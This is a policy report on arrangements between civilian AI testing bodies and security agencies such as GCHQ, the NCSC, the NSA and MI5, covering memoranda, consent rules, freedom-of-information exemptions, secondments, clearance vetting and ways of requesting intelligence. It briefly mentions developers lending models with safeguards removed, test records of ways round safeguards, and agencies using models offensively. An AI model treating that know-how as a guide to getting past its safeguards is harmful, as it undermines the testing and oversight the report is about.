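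The ICO and the NCSC review their agreement every two years. That is too slow for AI testing, since NSM-25, which defined the American centre's role, lasted less than twenty months. A yearly review would be better, with an extra one whenever the law changes. American companies that share information about cyber threats depend on liability protections in a 2015 statute. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a non-profit group's lawsuit, and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted. An official had warned that the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws would be in serious difficulty without them.

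The British memorandum has no exit clause. It is not binding, so either side can stop, but that leaves open what happens to the information already exchanged. An exit clause should set a notice period, require each side to return or destroy the other's material, and keep the confidentiality rules in force afterwards. It should also require the civilian body to tell developers when the agreement ends, because the agency may still have their material.

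### What the May 2026 testing agreements allow

Most of what a civilian AI body could offer a security agency belongs to a developer, such as an unreleased model, its scores, ways around its safeguards and its release date. The civilian body holds this material under an agreement with the developer and cannot promise the agency more than that agreement permits. It should therefore agree terms with the developer first, then write its memorandum with the agency to fit them.

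The American agreements of May 2026 allow evaluators "from across government" to take part in tests and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, which includes the NSA. They also support testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the new terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five leading American developers were covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

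Developers often give the centre models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses every request to do so. An agency that attacks foreign networks would also find these versions useful.

NIST described these terms in a press release, and the agreements do not appear to be public. The release leaves it unclear whether an NSA evaluator who helps with a test may take the results back to the NSA, or use them for anything other than testing. A developer should want exact wording on both points, because letting an agency's expert sit in on a test is very different from letting the agency have the model.

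### The NSA's request and the risk that developers withdraw

In August, Tim Kosiba said the NSA wanted access to all the models. DiMolfetta explained that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. A company that provides a model through its own service can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. That control is a drawback for the NSA. Parts of the agency had already lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a time during the export-control dispute, which gives it a reason to prefer its own copy.

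Offensive use is a realistic prospect. DiMolfetta cited New York Times reporting that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and was evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA obtained Mythos through special arrangements with Anthropic, so this does not show that a civilian tester passed the model on.

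In Britain, security agencies seem to have got access to a restricted model through a civilian body. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. At the time, Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release. It is not public whether Anthropic agreed to the British access, or on what terms the agencies could use the model. If Anthropic did agree, UK AISI has already solved much of the problem this section describes, and publishing the terms would help others.

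A developer has several reasons to object if its model reaches an agency in this way without its agreement. One is that the limits it negotiated would lose their force. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Defense Department ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the decision to kill. The department later demanded the model for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. If the department could have got the same model from a civilian tester without conditions, it would not have needed Anthropic's agreement.

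Foreign customers are another concern. A German bank might hesitate to buy from a company whose unreleased models help the NSA look for flaws in software the bank uses. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised companies to weigh the risks to their intellectual property and competitive position before joining the government's pre-release scheme.

Telling the government about a discovery can also have drawbacks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and the civilian centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A company that expects a frank report to delay its product may report less next time.

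But the companies did report, and the secret was kept for months. No developer is publicly known to have left a testing programme because an agency saw its model. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed defence contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, so contact with the military doesn't by itself deter them. A dissatisfied developer seems more likely to reduce its cooperation than to leave. It might deliver the model later, keep the safeguards on or stop lending engineers for the tests. The civilian body might not notice for some time that its results had become worse.

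### Purpose limits and consent rules

A purpose limit restricts an agency to the use for which it received the information. Executive Order 14409 provides for this in principle by making the access it offers the government subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements" and intellectual property protection, but it leaves the content of those requirements to the unpublished framework.

Such a limit gives an official a reason to refuse a colleague's request and gives the developer grounds for ending access. But people will still remember what they saw, and an NSA analyst who has watched a model find a new kind of flaw could still recognise it in a target's network a month later. The agreement can reduce this risk by keeping people who plan operations out of the tests and by logging every session. According to thezvi, Anthropic also used technical controls in its defence work, with software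 that flagged or blocked certain requests and engineers who could monitor use. It isn't known whether the contract guaranteed that monitoring or the department just tolerated it.

Consent rules require the civilian body to ask the developer before it passes something on. British agreements contain tested wording for this. The NCSC will not share what an organisation tells it about a cyber incident with the ICO unless the organisation consents. Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU*, a law firm's commentary, explained that clients hesitated to call the NCSC because they feared it would tell the regulator. Slaughter and May also noted that the ICO's 2024 memorandum with the National Crime Agency, the police body for serious and organised crime, repeats the rule. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency will remind a company that it may have a duty to report an incident, but will not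 report it on the company's behalf.

An AI body that copied this clause word for word would restrict the wrong flow of information. The British rule stops information from passing from the security side to the civilian side, because companies feared a fine. AI developers have more reason to worry about information passing from the civilian tester to the agency. The ICO memorandum has no general consent rule for that direction, and the ICO may give the NCSC details of a particular company's incident "where appropriate". The AI version has to state the rule for both directions.

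Asking for consent every time would be slow, could let a developer block a warning about its own product, and might reveal what the agency is interested in. Developers should therefore give most consent in advance, by category, when they sign their testing agreements. The following defaults are a suggestion, since no published agreement goes into this detail.

| What the civilian body holds | Default for a security agency |
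|---|---|
| Overall scores | May receive them, with notice to the developer |
| Records of dangerous answers | Named staff may read them, for testing and defence only |
| Unrepaired flaws that a model found in other companies' software | Cyber-defence staff may receive them in order to get them repaired |
| Ways round the model's safeguards | Developer consents each time |
| A model with its safeguards removed | May join supervised tests but keeps no copy |
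| Model weights | Must ask the developer directly |

The agreement also needs a written exception for emergencies, because without one staff would have to choose between breaking the agreement and withholding a warning. If a test shows that a model can shut down a power grid and an attack seems close, the civilian body should be able to warn a named official at the agency without waiting for consent. It should pass on only what the agency needs to act, and tell the developer as soon as it can.

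### Freedom-of-information law

Developers also worry that a journalist or competitor could obtain their secrets by requesting them. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI because it is part of a government department. Section 23 exempts information that comes directly or indirectly from the security bodies on a statutory list, or that relates to them. GCHQ is on the list, and its listing covers the NCSC. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not weigh the public interest in disclosure. An NCSC comment on a draft test is therefore exempt even when the only copy is on a UK AISI computer. Under the ICO memorandum, the ICO refers any request for such material to the NCSC, and UK AISI could adopt the same rule.

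Section 24 covers other information that officials need to withhold to safeguard national security. It could cover a paper from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is not on the section 23 list. Officials do have to weigh the public interest under section 24, and may have to disclose the paper if the case for disclosure is stronger.

Neither section exists to protect trade secrets. If a developer describes its training methods to UK AISI and no agency is involved, the institute would rely on section 41, which covers information given in confidence, or section 43, which covers commercial interests. A developer should therefore mark what it regards as confidential and say why, rather than assume that the word "security" in the institute's name protects the information.

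Three exemptions in the American Freedom of Information Act matter here. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as a 1959 law on the NSA's activities or the law on nuclear weapon design. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside parties. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A testing agreement should therefore state that promise explicitly.

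Because the American centre produces its findings itself, Exemption 4 covers them only to the extent that they reveal what the company supplied. One remedy is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and companies. It can protect results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied them.

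Two recent lawsuits suggest how much of a liaison agreement is likely to become public. Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework on reviewing AI models, the names of the companies taking part and the terms they accepted. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks, and officials had acknowledged that the framework is unclassified, so Exemption 1 should help the government little. In the other, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages about the Defense Department's AI contracts (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Officials had blacked out much of the text, but the pages still showed that all four companies had agreed to a two-way exchange of information with the military. Drafters of a liaison agreement should expect the public to read its main clauses one day. They can write those clauses for publication from the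 start and put the secret details in an annex.

### Passing information abroad

A foreign partner adds another set of rules because it has its own security agencies. On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum between UK AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which was still being set up. The two institutes will share knowledge of AI capabilities, risks and good testing practice, and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* added that staff exchanges may follow.

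Neither summary mentions classified material or companies' secrets. Safety bodies can easily share testing methods across borders, but they often can't share results. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased American model is good at attacking water systems, and it understands why this matters only because of a GCHQ report. To tell its Australian partner both the finding and why it matters, it would need consent from the developer and GCHQ. It would also have to know whether the Australians could pass the finding to their own signals-intelligence agency. A visiting Australian tester would raise the same question even if no documents were shared, because the tester would take home what they had learned.

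Britain depends on foreign consent for most of the models it tests, and in autumn 2026 it temporarily lost some of that access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. UK AISI did not get it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

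Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cited an unnamed American official who said that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American official's claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless the US government had already finished testing that model.

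The White House restored UK access to new AI models after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access to more than Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

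UK AISI's agreements with developers were voluntary, and Anthropic appears to have followed a request from its own government. Better drafting would not have prevented that, but the agreement could have required the company to tell the institute promptly about any such request and to say what would happen to tests already under way. A separate understanding between the two governments could have set a time limit on the American review, after which the British test would go ahead. Such cooperation seemed routine in 2024, when NIST announced that the American institute would work closely with its British partner on safety feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI.

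The episode also matters to GCHQ, because if British agencies get some of their access to American models through UK AISI, they can lose it whenever the institute does. A memorandum between UK AISI and GCHQ should therefore require the institute to warn GCHQ as soon as a developer restricts a model, so that GCHQ can raise it with the NSA.

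## Choosing and placing people: liaison officers, secondees and cleared staff

A memorandum can require an agency to comment on a draft test within ten working days, but someone still has to read the draft, know which secret report is relevant and find out what they are allowed to say. Organisations can fill this role in several ways. The table describes common government practice, because no civilian AI body appears to have published its own terms for these posts.

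| Placement | What the person may see | Whom they answer to | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer | What the host chooses to show a visitor | Their own organisation | The host stops inviting them, and they only forward messages |
| Secondee from the civilian body to the agency | Secret files that their task requires | The host for daily work, their employer for pay and career | They come home with knowledge they cannot use |
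| Secondee from the agency to the civilian body | Test results and developers' confidential material | The host for daily work, their employer for pay and career | Developers suspect them of reporting back |
| Member of a jointly staffed centre | Reports that the partners pool for the shared task | The head of the centre, and their employer for career | The centre takes scarce experts and their employer learns little |
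| Advisory board member | Board papers | Their own organisation | They are too senior, and present too rarely, to catch technical mistakes |
| Person hired from the agency | The civilian body's files, and the agency's only if it agrees | The civilian body | Their knowledge ages and outsiders doubt their independence |

### Liaison officers and secondees

The NSA and GCHQ have kept senior liaison officers in each other's countries for decades. Such an officer may have a high clearance and a desk in the host's building, but they do no work for the host, so the need-to-know rule lets them read little. They mainly get to know the host's staff. A UK AISI officer who spent three days a week at GCHQ would learn which team follows chemical weapons, and could walk over to ask whether a planned test looked sensible.

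A liaison officer openly reports to their home organization, which keeps loyalties clear but makes the host's staff careful about what they say. An officer with nothing to offer soon gets fewer invitations and ends up forwarding emails that two technical teams could have exchanged directly. The civilian body can reduce this risk by sending someone who has run evaluations and can answer some of the agency's questions on the spot.

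A secondee does the host's work under one of the host's managers. That work gives them a need to know, so they usually see far more than a liaison officer with the same clearance. In exchange, they should not report the host's business to their home employer without permission. A secondee who reports without permission is acting as an undeclared liaison officer, and the host will probably end the secondment when it finds out.

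A secondee's loyalties can still be divided, because their home employer decides on their next promotion. Suppose a GCHQ analyst on loan to UK AISI sees a model find a flaw in a router that GCHQ would like to break into. UK AISI would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw, while the analyst's future managers might prefer to keep it secret. The secondment letter should specify that UK AISI's disclosure rules apply and that UK AISI writes the analyst's appraisal. It should also bar the analyst from decisions in which GCHQ has an operational interest. Developers should know that a GCHQ analyst is working at UK AISI.

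A tester on loan to GCHQ may come back after a year knowing that two of UK AISI's chemistry questions measure nothing useful, but unable to explain because the reasons are secret. Colleagues who spent months on those questions will want to know why before they drop them. Before the loan ends, the tester and GCHQ can agree in writing on a few things the tester may say, such as "replace these two questions", though GCHQ will sometimes refuse even that.

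The public commitments to exchange AI staff, including the one with Australia, are between civilian bodies. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to exchange talent between their institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. But Satariano and Mozur's *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that UK AISI has staff from British intelligence agencies. It is unclear how many are on loan and how many have changed employer.

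### Local police beside intelligence analysts

An American counter-terrorism scheme offers better evidence of what happens when outsiders work beside intelligence analysts. After 11 September 2001, local police complained that federal agencies gave them too little information, or information too vague to act on. In 2007 Congress created the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group, which brought state, local and tribal officers into the National Counterterrorism Center, where federal analysts combine intelligence on terrorism. Firefighters and health officials joined later. Members typically stayed for about a year.

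The law assigned these officers to advise the analysts on what local officials needed, and to help them write versions of reports that were unclassified or at the lowest possible classification. This gave the officers a need to know, because they could not help rewrite a report without reading it. They answered to a senior official from the Department of Homeland Security, who ran the group and reported to the center's director. The group's deputy head came from the FBI.

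An outsider is useful in this position because they notice omissions that an analyst might miss. An analyst might write that a group has discussed using a toxic gas and consider the report complete. A firefighter would ask what symptoms an ambulance crew should look for and how close the crew could safely go. If a report said that a hostile group was "using AI for malware", an AI tester could ask which model the group used and what the group could not do without it.

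The officers could not send intelligence home themselves. Finished reports went out through the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, so a detective might read about a threat to their own city and have to wait for someone else to pass it on. Many police stations also had no room or computer approved for highly classified material, and officers who returned to them could tell their chiefs little of what they had learned.

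Another weakness was that a handful of officers had to speak for about 18,000 American police forces, and a detective from a large city may not know what a rural sheriff needs. UK AISI would have less of this problem because it is a single organisation. But a chemist on loan to GCHQ still could not speak for the institute's cyber testers, which is a reason to send at least one person for each main risk.

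The evidence shows more about how Congress designed the group than about what the group achieved. In 2010 Congress added a yearly assessment of the group's performance, including feedback from the people who received its reports, so it evidently wanted to know more about the results. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team replaced the group in 2013 and kept local responders in a central role. That suggests federal agencies found the outsiders useful enough to keep, though it doesn't show that their advice prevented any attacks.

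AI testers would probably have a stronger position than these police officers had. The officers came mainly to read intelligence, while testers can also offer a skill the agency needs.

### Part-time secondees in Industry 100

The NCSC's Industry 100 scheme shows that a secondee doesn't have to leave their job. The NCSC announced it in 2017, aiming to bring in 100 people from private companies. They work alongside its staff part-time, typically between a day a month and a day a week, and their employers keep paying them. The NCSC gets people who know how a bank or a telephone network runs in practice, at little cost. The company gets an employee who better understands the threats but can't repeat everything they have learned.

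A part-time loan would suit a civilian AI body that cannot spare an evaluator for a year. An evaluator who spent one day a week at GCHQ could still keep up with new models, whereas one who spent a full year away might return with outdated skills. The evaluator could also ask a question at GCHQ one day and, if the answer was unclassified, try it out at the civilian body the next.

A part-time secondee has to keep the two jobs separate every week, whereas a full-time secondee faces the worst of that problem once, on returning to their home organisation. A part-timer may attend a secret briefing in the morning and meet a developer in the afternoon, and could easily forget where they learned something. They will also often be absent when an urgent question comes up, though having two people share the role on different days would help.

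Under a scheme like Industry 100, AI developers' engineers could also work part-time in an agency. They know the models best, so defenders could learn a great deal from them. But an engineer might see a rival's weaknesses, or learn which of their employer's products worries the agency. The NCSC's other secondees can have similar conflicts of interest, but there are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so it is harder to find work that doesn't involve a competitor. It would be safer for these engineers to work only on general methods, without access to results about named models.

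### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

A jointly staffed centre puts people from several organisations to work on one task under one head. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, set up such a centre for AI in 2026, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre on 13 October in his annual speech on threats. The centre is inside MI5 and draws on experts from UK AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*).

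Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quoted much of the speech. McCallum said the centre would produce "all-source assessments", which combine secret reports with open information, to "separate the bluster from the realities". He also said MI5, GCHQ and MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) were working closely with UK AISI.

Such an assessment needs knowledge from both sides. MI5 can investigate what a group wants to do and whom it has recruited, and UK AISI can measure how much a model would help. McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Constantin reported that McCallum worries most about misuse involving biological weapons, which has not happened yet. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin also cited, said that AI amplifies expertise people already have, and that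 materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. A model's high score on a biology test is therefore little help in judging a particular group until someone finds out whether the group has a trained biologist and a laboratory.

MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. The older one, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, dates from 2003 and is probably the best guide to how the new one will work. It brought together staff from 16 departments and agencies under a head who answers to MI5's director general. It sets the national threat level for international terrorism independently of ministers. A centre can therefore sit inside an agency and still make its own judgement, though MI5 has more control than it would if the centre were housed somewhere neutral.

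Partners can share a building without merging their powers. In an earlier speech, *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update*, McCallum described MI5 officers working beside police at the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre while keeping "separate identities, powers and responsibilities". If the AI centre follows the same rule, a UK AISI tester working there will not acquire MI5's powers, and MI5 will gain no right to use the models that developers have lent to UK AISI.

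MI5 has not said publicly how many people UK AISI contributes or whether they work at MI5 full-time. Drawing on experts could mean having a dozen people work there permanently or keeping a list of people to phone. Permanent moves would be harder on UK AISI, because few people are both cleared and good at testing models. If three of them move to MI5, the institute has three fewer people to check its own tests against classified information.

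A joint assessment can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the testers think a model gives very little help with a pathogen, while MI5's analysts are alarmed by a group that has been using the model. The two sides may settle on "moderate concern", which neither believes. The centre should let its experts record a dissent in the finished text. UK AISI should also ask that at least one of its test designers be able to read the assessments, since otherwise it will contribute expertise to the centre but learn little from it.

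### From an advisory board to a director from GCHQ

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce's first progress report listed seven initial members of its advisory board (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Three were from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a senior doctor, and a technology investor who was vice-chair.

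Board members advised the taskforce but did not run it. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the science secretary, while Keast-Butler was still leading GCHQ. A board seat is useful when a request gets stuck, because a director can ask their own staff why nobody has answered. It does little to improve a test, since the head of GCHQ will not review individual chemistry questions. The board's discussions do not appear to be public, so its influence on the taskforce is hard to judge.

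In autumn 2025, GCHQ's former AI chief, Adam Beaumont, became interim director of the UK AI Security Institute. According to the government's biography, *Interim Director*, he had led an AI research laboratory and had experience of crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Both were predictions based on Beaumont's career, made before he had done much in the job.

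Beaumont, a GCHQ veteran, formally reported to civilians. According to the government page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, his predecessor, Oliver Ilott, had become the science department's interim director general for AI, and his responsibilities included the institute. Ilott had built the institute as a civilian body, so the department had a good chance of noticing any change of direction.

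Someone hired from an agency knows what information each of its teams holds, which an outsider couldn't learn from any public guide. But the need-to-know rule usually prevents former officials, such as those from GCHQ, from seeing new reports, and their knowledge of old ones becomes less useful each month. Hiring from an agency therefore gives a civilian body a good start, but the body still needs regular contact with the agency.

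Beaumont spent less than a year at the institute. In August 2026 he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The AI Security Institute had called him GCHQ's "former" chief AI officer, which suggested a hire, but his return made the appointment look more like a loan. The terms of the appointment do not appear to be public. They matter because a director who expects to go back to an agency has a personal reason not to annoy it. There is no public sign that this affected Beaumont's decisions, but the institute could avoid the suspicion by publishing any right of return when it appoints someone.

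Henry de Zoete now directs the institute. He was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. UKTN reported that Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, joined as chief strategy officer. Their published careers include no intelligence agency post, so liaison officers and secondees matter more than they did under Beaumont.

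There is even some doubt about which department oversees them. UKTN described the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as "now scrapped", but the web page with the November letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still placed the institute inside it. A secondment letter should therefore name a supervising post within the institute, because that post is less likely than a department to disappear in a reorganisation.

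### Why many specialists cannot get a clearance

Most of these placements require a clearance, which many good AI researchers cannot get. Britain's two main levels for this work are Security Check, which allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, which allows regular access to Top Secret material. Applicants should normally have lived in the UK for about five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Departments can make exceptions, but vetting officers need records and people they can question, and these are hard to find when an applicant has lived mostly abroad. GCHQ also requires its employees to be British citizens.

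American rules are stricter about citizenship. Normally, only US citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the government could release to that person's country. A Canadian expert might get some useful access, while a Chinese or Iranian expert would get almost none.

AI research draws people from all over the world, so these rules exclude a large part of the field. Slow and restrictive clearance can prevent experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, said Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Satariano and Mozur reported that Xander Davies, an American who joined the institute after graduating from Harvard, leads its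 red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A new recruit with the same history would normally have to wait years to meet the residence expectation for Developed Vetting.

Those who do qualify still have to wait. UK Security Vetting has aimed to complete most Security Checks within 25 working days and most Developed Vetting cases within 95 (about four and a half months). The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found in January 2023 that UK Security Vetting was missing its targets. In the United States, a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the investigations. Waiting times can change a good deal within a year, so anyone planning an arrangement should ask the relevant vetting office for its latest figures.

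A civilian body can solve part of the problem by teaching. An expert who cannot enter a secret meeting can still explain to cleared officials how models work and how tests go wrong. Wallich and a colleague at UK AISI developed training on frontier AI that reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider. If an agency's analysts took such a course, they could apply it to secret material the teacher would never see.

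The body can also divide its work so that foreign specialists develop the open methods and a smaller cleared group applies them to classified questions. The cleared group may then begin to overrule everyone else for reasons it cannot give. An uncleared researcher who hears "we can't use that result, and I can't say why" several times a year may well leave. The head of testing should therefore have a clearance, so that someone responsible for both groups can check that the secret reason exists and is sound.

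### How many people to keep in vetting

The longer vetting takes, the more replacements a civilian body must have in vetting at any time to cover staff turnover. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a body wants to keep 12 cleared staff, who stay for 24 months on average. It loses an average of 0.5 people a month (12 ÷ 24). If 80% of candidates pass vetting, an average of 0.625 candidates must start it each month to replace them (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If vetting takes nine months, the body must keep between five and six people in vetting just to stay the same size (0.625 × 9 ≈ 5.6).

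The number of candidates in vetting would fall to just under four if vetting took six months, or if it still took nine months but staff stayed for three years. If only 60% of candidates passed, the number would rise to 7.5. The civilian body has little control over the vetting office's queue but more over pay, promotion and interesting work, so keeping cleared staff longer may be the more practical remedy.

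These are averages, and people don't leave at regular intervals. On the same assumptions, four or five people would leave in a typical nine-month period, but there is about a one-in-six chance that seven or more would. If that happened, the body would be short of cleared staff for months, however quickly it reacted. It could prepare by having a few existing employees vetted before they need access, if the vetting office's rules allow it.

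Candidates with only a conditional job offer may accept another job during the nine-month wait, so it is better to employ them immediately on unclassified tests. UK AISI is large enough to employ five or six people this way. This would be harder for CAISSI, which has a budget of $10 million. If each person cost $200,000 a year, those in vetting would cost about $1.1 million, or 11% of the budget, on top of $2.4 million for the 12 who already had clearances.

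A new body has the hardest start, because it would need to put 15 people through vetting to get its first 12 cleared staff, and none would be available for nine months. Until then, it could borrow cleared staff from the agency, but these secondees would be the only people in the body able to check what the agency told it. Each secondment should therefore have an end date that matches the arrival of the body's own cleared staff.

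## Finding out what the other side needs

A good liaison officer soon learns what worries the host organisation, but that knowledge is lost when the officer leaves, so the two sides also need a way to make requests in writing.

Organisations that cannot read each other's files can still tell each other what decisions they have to make. For example, UK AISI can tell GCHQ when it must finalise its chemistry test, say by March, and which obstacles the test assumes. UK AISI doesn't need secret knowledge to do this, and a GCHQ analyst can then judge which reports are relevant. No civilian AI body appears to have published its questions to an agency or its schedule of meetings, so most of the examples and time limits that follow are suggestions based on general intelligence practice.

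### Standing questions

Intelligence agencies work from requirements, which are written statements of what a customer wants to know. Managers use them to decide what to collect and who should receive it. A standing question is a requirement that stays open until the customer withdraws it, so testers who submit one don't have to guess when there is news. If they have asked about changes in how armed groups make toxins, an analyst who learns of such a change has a reason to call them promptly.

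Each question should come with the decision it serves, the date of that decision, the highest classification the asker can handle and the smallest answer that would help. The smallest answer matters most, because an agency may be able to release a yes or no even when the full file is secret. For example, a civilian body can ask whether its test still measures a step that holds terrorist groups back from making a toxin, instead of asking how they make it.

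A civilian body can also send the agency the assumptions behind its tests. Suppose a biology test rests on 40 assumptions, such as "purification is the hardest step". An analyst can read them all in an hour and notice an outdated one that the testers would never have thought to ask about. This is probably the best approach when testers don't know what to ask, because they only have to show their reasoning.

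The agency also needs a list of questions. It might ask which tasks required an expert's help six months ago and no longer do, or which kinds of software flaw new models find much more often than older ones did. The civilian body can answer as far as its agreements with developers allow. Ten questions a side is plenty, since staff stop consulting a long list. Both sides should revise their lists every quarter.

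Brigadier General Matt Ross, who heads an American team that tests defences against drones, recently asked the intelligence agencies for "authoritative assessments of what we should be thinking about", according to *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026). He also warned that people easily confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat. AI testers, who have no threat intelligence of their own, could ask the agencies for similar assessments.

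### Requests for information

A formal request for information is a single question with a reference number, a named owner and a deadline. It suits matters the standing list doesn't cover. If the request isn't urgent, one working day to acknowledge it and ten to reply would be reasonable.

American rules already treat civilian departments as customers of the intelligence agencies. *Executive Branch Intelligence Customers* (2013), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, required each agency to name contacts, including at least one at the unclassified level, and list them on its public website. An official with no clearance and no acquaintances in the agency could therefore start a conversation. The agency then had to tell the customer how it would meet the customer's need or why it would not. A department could take a dispute over restricted material to a review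 board through its senior intelligence coordinator. The directive is weak on timing, because it asked only for a "timely" response.

The request form should allow "we cannot answer" as a reply, so that testers aren't left waiting and can design a test that works whatever the answer is. But if GCHQ says "we have nothing" whenever its files are empty, and "we cannot answer" only when it holds a secret, each refusal confirms that a secret exists. On sensitive subjects, an agency should therefore refuse in the same words whether or not it holds anything, as American agencies do when they "neither confirm nor deny" having records. Any reason it gives for refusing will also have to be vague.

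### What a question can give away

Suppose GCHQ asks UK AISI whether a new model can find flaws in one brand of industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps and valves. The testers can infer that GCHQ has seen an attack on that controller, is worried about British plants that use it, or wants to break into a foreign plant that does. If the question arrives the day after a waterworks fails abroad, they can narrow down the reason. The testers thus learn part of what is in a GCHQ report without being shown it.

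A civilian body's questions can also reveal confidential information. If UK AISI asks about an obscure enzyme, GCHQ's chemists may guess that an unreleased model suggested it. UK AISI may have promised the developer that it would keep the model's answers confidential.

An asker can hide a specific interest by asking a broader question. "How good are current models at finding flaws in industrial controllers?" reveals little, and the answer may be enough. Ross could describe the drone request at a public forum because it was so general. But broad questions get less detailed answers. A spokesman for the task force told Vincent that what works in Alaska may not work in Arizona, so somebody still has to ask about particular places.

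Bundling hides the real question among others without making it less specific. GCHQ could ask UK AISI about ten controllers when only one matters. If all ten look equally likely, a tester who guesses will be right one time in ten, but UK AISI has to run ten tests to answer one question. If GCHQ asks about that controller again, it should repeat the original ten, because if the other nine are new, the one that matters will be the only name on both lists. The other nine also have to be plausible, since a tester could rule out obsolete products.

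An agency can also bundle its replies. An analyst who finds that one of the 40 assumptions is outdated could ask the testers to recheck five. The testers would waste some effort on the other four, but they could not tell from the request alone which one the secret concerns. Sending lists on fixed dates, such as the first day of every quarter, keeps their timing from revealing that something has just happened.

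### Briefings and joint exercises

Some answers make little sense without context, which a short briefing can supply. An analyst speaks to three or four cleared testers for half an hour, takes questions and leaves no papers behind. Before the meeting ends, the two sides should write down what the testers may tell their uncleared colleagues. Testers should give briefings too, because a demonstration of what a model did last week may remind an analyst of a report that no written question would have brought to mind.

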